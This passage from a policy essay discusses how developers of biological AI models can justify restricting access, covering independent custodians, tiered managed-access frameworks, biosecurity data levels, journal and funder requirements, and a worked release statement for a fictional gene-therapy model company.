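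### Why low uptake does not show that distrust caused it

Many of these models may not need safeguards. Yassif told the workshop that most computational tools in biology do not present high risks. A more useful figure would be the share of hazardous models that have safeguards, but people would first have to agree on which models are hazardous.

In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu says there is no "expert-backed guidance" on which data pose meaningful risks, so some developers make their best guess. Curtis and colleagues knew of no developer that had decided in advance which test results would require a safeguard. Even a developer who trusted every safety claim in the field would have trouble knowing what to do.

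Safeguards are also harder to build into a protein model than into a chatbot, which can refuse a request that sounds malicious. A protein model receives only sequences or coordinates, which do not reveal what the user intends. Chan and colleagues conclude that safety has to depend mostly on measures outside the model, such as access controls. Those cost money, and the universities that produce the vast majority of published biological AI models have less of it than the companies behind the leading language models. Those companies can also filter requests on their own servers. These differences probably explain much of the gap between 95% and 1.4%.

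Many biologists also pay little attention to misuse. For *Unmet Expectations* (2025), Greene, Relman and Palmer surveyed 127 life scientists at a US research university in January and February 2022. Only 13% had received training about deliberate misuse, compared with 70% for laboratory accidents. Among the postdocs, students and staff who answered a question about how often they considered deliberate misuse of their laboratory's work, the most common answer was never or almost never. Only one of 24 considered it as often as they thought a typical scientist should. Most participants thought career pressures either discouraged scientists from considering risks or made no difference.

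The respondents worked with living organisms, cells or viruses and may not have built models. But they answered more than a year before Google DeepMind withheld the AlphaMissense weights and two years before the protests over AlphaFold 3, so biologists were neglecting misuse before either dispute could have made them cynical about it.

Distrust of companies may have made developers less likely to adopt safeguards. To find out, researchers could ask developers which safeguards they considered and why they dropped them. If many said they feared colleagues would accuse them of protecting a product, that would be direct evidence that distrust played a part. If most said they had never thought about misuse, or had no money for access controls, training and funding would probably do more to increase the use of safeguards than greater trust in companies.

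## Making a biosecurity reason checkable

Scientists who doubt a developer's biosecurity reason for closing a model usually cannot test it. Developers, journals and funders can change this by letting someone with no commercial interest see the evidence or make the decision. Each approach has drawbacks and can fail.

### Giving the decision to an outside custodian

When Microsoft published its DNA screening study in Science in October 2025, it withheld the sensitive data and code and put a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), in charge of access to them. Before publication, Microsoft consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full transparency to make the work reproducible, and others urged restraint.

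Researchers who want the material tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The data and code are divided into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most hazardous software. Approved users sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. The material can be declassified when the risks subside, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the programme permanently.

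Giving the access decision to a custodian with no product to sell takes it away from the party that could gain from secrecy. If a company controls access and a rival applies, the company benefits by refusing and can give biosecurity as the reason. The custodian gains nothing by turning away a qualified competitor. An endowment protects the custodian's independence, because a company that paid its bills each year could threaten to stop.

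Separate custody also discourages companies from using biosecurity as a pretext. A company that cites biosecurity only to keep a model from its rivals would not want a committee that might give those rivals the model. Agreeing to a custodian is therefore better evidence of sincerity than a safety statement, which doesn't require the company to give anything up. Microsoft's material had no obvious market, so the company gave up little. A drug company that handed over the weights of a valuable model would provide much stronger evidence, but it would also have more reason to refuse.

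A custodian can still make biased decisions. Biosecurity is a small field, and committee members may have worked with the developer or hope for its funding. They may also be too cautious, since they would face far more criticism for approving an attacker than for refusing an honest scientist. A custodian could reduce both problems by publishing its members' interests and the number of requests it refuses, and by letting applicants appeal. If non-disclosure terms are too broad, a researcher who finds that the material is harmless may be unable to publish the evidence.

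Carter and Butchello describe an unnamed organisation that had very similar material and expected to spend staff time on every applicant and pay lawyers to draft the agreements. Microsoft did not say how large its endowment was, but invented numbers can illustrate the scale. If 300 requests a year each take two hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour, reviewing them costs $60,000 a year. An endowment that pays out 4% a year would need $1.5 million to cover that. Few university laboratories could afford this alone, but many could share one custodian.

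### The managed access framework

A developer also has to decide how strict the checks on users should be. In January 2026, Carter and Butchello proposed a framework with four risk levels, based on how much a tool could help someone cause harm. At levels 2 to 4, the rules are looser for people who use the tool through an API than for those who receive the full model, because the host can monitor use.

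| Risk level | Carter and Butchello's example | Who may have the full model | Who may use an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general protein or genome model that nobody has validated in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity, and is unlikely to work on other viruses | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
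| 4, high | Learned from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data on what their variants do | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason |

The developer identifies a legitimate user by checking an email address or phone number and confirming that the person belongs to a relevant institution or group. If users also need a reason for access, the developer might hold a video call or ask for government identification, and look for publications or other signs that the person is a scientist. If access is for a specific project, the developer might ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

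#### Classifying AlphaProteo

Carter and Butchello do not classify AlphaProteo, but a reviewer can use their criteria to do so. They list the design of more harmful toxins among the possible misuses of protein engineering tools. They would consider a higher level for a tool that produces new designs, especially if laboratory tests show that the designs work, and for one that works across many organisms. AlphaProteo's binders worked against seven varied targets. But the model was trained on public data, and Carter and Butchello are more concerned about models that use new experimental data, particularly on pathogens. Level 2 or 3 seems reasonable for AlphaProteo.

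At level 3, any identifiable, legitimate user could have used AlphaProteo through an API. Even at level 4, a scientist with a suitable project could have received the full model. No level in the framework excludes all outsiders, so a developer that refuses everyone needs a further reason. The checks don't exclude companies either, since one of them is whether the user's "company or institution has a relevant mission". So a developer that follows the framework and also bans commercial use should give a commercial reason for the ban.

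AlphaFold 3 closely resembles the level 1 example, so it would count as safe to release to anyone. But classifications can be disputed. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, a public list of what developers have said and done about misuse, describes AlphaFold 3 as a possible protein design tool, but Griffin and colleagues said it could not design proteins.

A developer that classifies its own model can choose the level that suits its business. Carter and Butchello recommend involving biosecurity experts, but they acknowledge that the field has no established way to assign levels. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) raises the same problem from the developers' side, saying that until security experts define the threats more clearly, it is uncertain which tools need managed access and who should run it. Yassif says the Nuclear Threat Initiative will next define the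 risk tiers more clearly and work with partners on a demonstration platform.

#### Who the checks keep out

Checks on legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried that scientists at newer or poorer organisations, especially in the Global South, would be at a disadvantage, and one wanted a person rather than software to judge the applications. Some scientists might also hesitate to identify themselves, fearing that their research interests could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. An API can help poorer laboratories because they don't need their own computing power, but only if they can afford the fees.

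Reviewing access requests can also delay research. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, the form for scientists who need its restricted keywords or sequences, states that a review may take up to 30 days. That delay is manageable for a three-year project but could be a serious problem in the first month of an outbreak.

The checks can also fail to stop people who intend misuse. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on when AI models should refuse biological requests, points out that users can share their login details and that confirming someone's identity does not reveal their intentions. If an AI agent can rebuild a simple tool from its published description, as in ReproBAIT, such people can avoid the checks altogether.

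Academics have little incentive to take on this work. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, says that it took years to persuade these committees to value open-source software. Most committees would not yet count a managed release as a comparable achievement, and the laboratory would have to keep paying to host the model.

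### When managed access becomes a sales channel

A company can use the same system to screen out misusers and to find customers. Carter and Butchello note that many companies already give fuller access to users who meet stricter criteria. One foundation in their case studies controls access to its datasets mainly so that the scientists who contributed them can publish first.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for life sciences* describes a programme in which organisations give information about themselves and their proposed uses before they get fuller access to the company's general models for biology. OpenAI says this helps it tell credible users from people with no legitimate scientific need. It probably does, but OpenAI also sells AI models, and it learns from the applications which organisations want them and why. NTI lists similar programmes for OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind and Anthropic's Claude Science.

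Outsiders can check a company's biosecurity reason for closing a model by looking at how it treats applicants who are safe but unprofitable. If a qualified scientist with no budget can't get access, the company is screening partly by ability to pay. If a competitor's scientists face stricter checks than a customer's, the checks are protecting its business. A company could address both concerns by having a custodian approve users, keeping the applications from its sales staff, and publishing how many applicants of each type it accepts.

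### The 2024 protein design commitments

Protein designers had already agreed on some principles for these decisions. In October 2023, the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design hosted a meeting on AI safety that led to Responsible AI x Biodesign's *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024). By April 2025, 186 scientists had signed it.

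The signatories promised to evaluate their software continuously and to "identify and mitigate all meaningful safety and security risks". They listed ways to do this, including testing a system and resolving any meaningful risks before release, and limiting the release if some risks remain. They also said that assessments should consider how much the model, its weights, its data and its methods would each add to existing risks, which is close to requiring a marginal risk assessment for each component.

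The signatories wrote that nobody should overstate safety risks or use them as an "unjustified excuse to limit open science". They treat openness as the default and say developers should restrict a system only if they have identified a meaningful risk that they cannot resolve. Developers should then disclose that risk to "appropriate audiences", which could mean telling a few experts in confidence.

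A reviewer can hold signatories to these words. Vinicius Zambaldi, first author of the AlphaProteo report, is a signatory, so it would be fair to ask Zambaldi which risk the team identified and whom it told. Neither answer is in the public documents, but the team may have told the experts it consulted.

The commitments are weaker than they may sound. The signatories offered evaluating models before release only as one possible way to meet a broader promise, although *AI and biosecurity* summarised the commitments as a promise to do so. Signing is voluntary, and the text sets no penalty for breaking a promise. People also signed as individuals, and a signature does not imply that their institution endorses the statement, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. Generate:Biomedicines' *Responsible Use of AI* (2026) likewise describes several of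 the company's senior staff as "individual signatories". A company can therefore benefit from its scientists' good reputation without promising anything itself.

### Biosecurity data levels

A developer that keeps training data secret for biosecurity reasons should be able to say what makes the data dangerous. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposed five biosecurity data levels (BDLs) that would give developers and reviewers a common scale. The controls get stricter at each level.

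| Level | Type of data | Proposed control on access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | None, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or other eukaryotes | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Accredited identity |
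| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity | Pre-screening |

The controls would apply only to newly created data. Yassif argues that trying to remove pathogen data already on the internet would probably be futile and could harm public health, but that scientists have not yet generated most of the data future models will need.

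With such a scale, a company could not easily pass off a commercial secret as a hazard. A private collection of antibody structures would normally be BDL-0, so the company would have to give a commercial reason for withholding it. The levels could also weaken the case for closing models because, as Bloomfield and colleagues point out, releasing a model's weights is less worrying if misusers can't get the data they need to retrain it.

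Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. They propose these safeguards partly because committees at the National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and appeals there are difficult or impossible. They would apply the rules to companies as well as government-funded scientists, and lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a major outbreak.

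For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues propose secure computing systems where scientists can run their code without downloading the data. The systems would check results before releasing them. Such systems are expensive, especially if scientists need to train large models on them. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest public funding to build them and usage fees to help run them, though fees would again be hardest on poor laboratories.

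The levels also assume that a model needs data on what viruses do in order to predict it. That may prove wrong, since some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will replicate and spread. If more models can do this, regulators may want to restrict much more data. A broad restriction would give companies an official reason to keep commercially valuable data secret, so the definitions need to stay narrow.

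### What journals and funders can require

#### Code access for reviewers

Roland Dunbrack asked for AlphaFold 3's code during peer review and never received it. A journal can prevent this by making reviewers' access to the code a condition of review, even when it lets authors withhold it from the public. Carter and Butchello suggest that a hosting platform could give reviewers the full code, data and weights where necessary. Reviewers could run the model on a secure machine without being able to copy it.

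Someone has to pay for the computing, and reviewers have to spend more time. The company may also object that the reviewers best able to judge a model often work for its rivals. It can reasonably ask the journal to exclude direct competitors, but the review proves little if the company chooses the reviewers. A specialist in protein structure may be unable to judge a biosecurity claim, so the journal would also need a biosecurity reviewer.

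Journals can also be too strict. A US national laboratory told Carter and Butchello that its government sponsor had restricted access to one of the lab's epidemic models, and that few journals would publish results from a model that was not open. Reviewer access would let editors make exceptions for such groups without taking every developer's word.

#### Published risk assessments

A developer can publish a summary of its risk assessment even when the details are too dangerous to release. A custodian can hold the details and confirm that they support the summary.

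The developer should also publish the instructions it gave its reviewers, because these can affect the outcome. At the National Academies workshop, Nick Sofroniew said that EvolutionaryScale had asked outside experts whether its model made harm more likely or easier, and whether the benefits of release outweighed the risks. The company told the experts to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks rather than hypothetical ones, and they agreed with one another fairly easily. Sofroniew thought the instructions might explain why these experts disagreed less than the reviewers of Microsoft's screening study. A company could get the answer it wanted by asking reviewers about only one kind of risk.

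A common format would help too. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that developers of general-purpose models use such different methods and baselines that their biological risk evaluations are hard to compare. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository* makes it easy to see whether a developer consulted experts or ran an evaluation, but its checklist doesn't show how well either was done.

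#### Review dates and separate reasons

A restriction with no review date can outlast the risk that justified it, as may have happened with AlphaMissense. Adding a date takes the developer only some staff time. But a company can renew a restriction automatically, so each review should require it to compare the model with the latest open tools and publish the result.

Journals can also ask authors to state their commercial and safety restrictions separately, which AlphaProteo's developers did not do. Companies may dislike revealing which components they consider most valuable. They could also label everything a safety restriction, but would be less likely to if that meant giving up control to a custodian.

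#### Conditions on funding

Funders can act earlier than journals. Organisations that join NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) pledge to review biosecurity before funding a project and to check afterwards that researchers follow good practice. A funder could also require a release plan at the start, before the team knows how valuable its model will be. Such a plan is better evidence of the team's motive than one written after a drug company has made an offer.

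The compact is also open to venture capitalists, who profit if the companies they fund keep valuable models private. Their reviews may still catch real hazards, but these investors are not neutral judges of whether a model should be open. Funders' conditions do not apply to a company that pays for its own research.

### A release statement for an invented model

Suppose a fictional company, Wexcombe Bio, develops a model that redesigns the outer shell of adeno-associated virus (AAV), which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Many patients are immune to the natural virus, so the model designs shells that their immune systems will not recognise. This matches Carter and Butchello's level 3 example. The company trained the model on public sequences and its own measurements of 40,000 variants.

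On 1 March 2027, Wexcombe publishes a paper with a full description of the method, the code to run the model and a summary of its risk assessment. It issues this statement about everything else:

| Withheld component | Reason | Evidence | Custodian | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, from people who have not passed user checks | **Safety.** The model might help someone alter a related virus to evade immunity | It clearly outperformed the best open tool on a related but harmless virus | Independent non-profit | 1 March 2028, unless the custodian renews the restriction and publishes its reasons |
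| Right to use the weights commercially | **Commercial.** The company sells licences | Published prices and terms | Wexcombe | 1 March 2029 |
| Training code | **Commercial.** Rivals could use it to build a competing model | Journal reviewers ran the code and confirmed the paper's results | Wexcombe | 1 March 2029 |
| Measurements of the 2,000 variants best at evading immunity | **Safety.** Someone could use them to train another model | Outside experts classed them as BDL-3 | Independent non-profit | 1 March 2028, on the same terms as the weights |
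| Measurements of the other 38,000 variants | **Commercial.** They were expensive to produce | Outside experts found no significant hazard | Wexcombe | 1 September 2028 |

The statement commits the company to what it would do if the safety concern disappeared. It would let academics download the weights but still require other companies to get a licence until March 2029. Readers can therefore tell that biosecurity is the only reason for keeping the weights from academics, and that the commercial motive is enough by itself to stop rivals from using them in products.

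They can also challenge each row separately. AAV is not known to cause disease, so one critic might argue that BDL-3 is too high for the 2,000 variants. Another might object that a model trained on the other 38,000 measurements would also learn what the immune system recognises, and that the company should not have been free to sell them. Both arguments are about biology, so experts could settle them without discussing the company's character.

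Wexcombe could still abuse the system by calling its most valuable data hazardous, but the custodian could then share that data with a rival's scientists if they passed the checks. Wexcombe might also try to influence the custodian through funding, so it should pay the full cost in advance. Wexcombe could pay for a free hosted version to avoid excluding poor laboratories, and the custodian could accept a colleague's reference from applicants with few publications.

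The commercial restrictions end automatically on their end dates, because the company loses only money if it chose a date badly. The custodian has to decide whether to renew the safety restrictions, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. A cautious committee might keep renewing them, so each renewal requires naming the best open tool available and showing that Wexcombe's model is still more dangerous. If an open model has caught up by March 2028, the safety restriction on the weights should end, even if Wexcombe would prefer to keep it.
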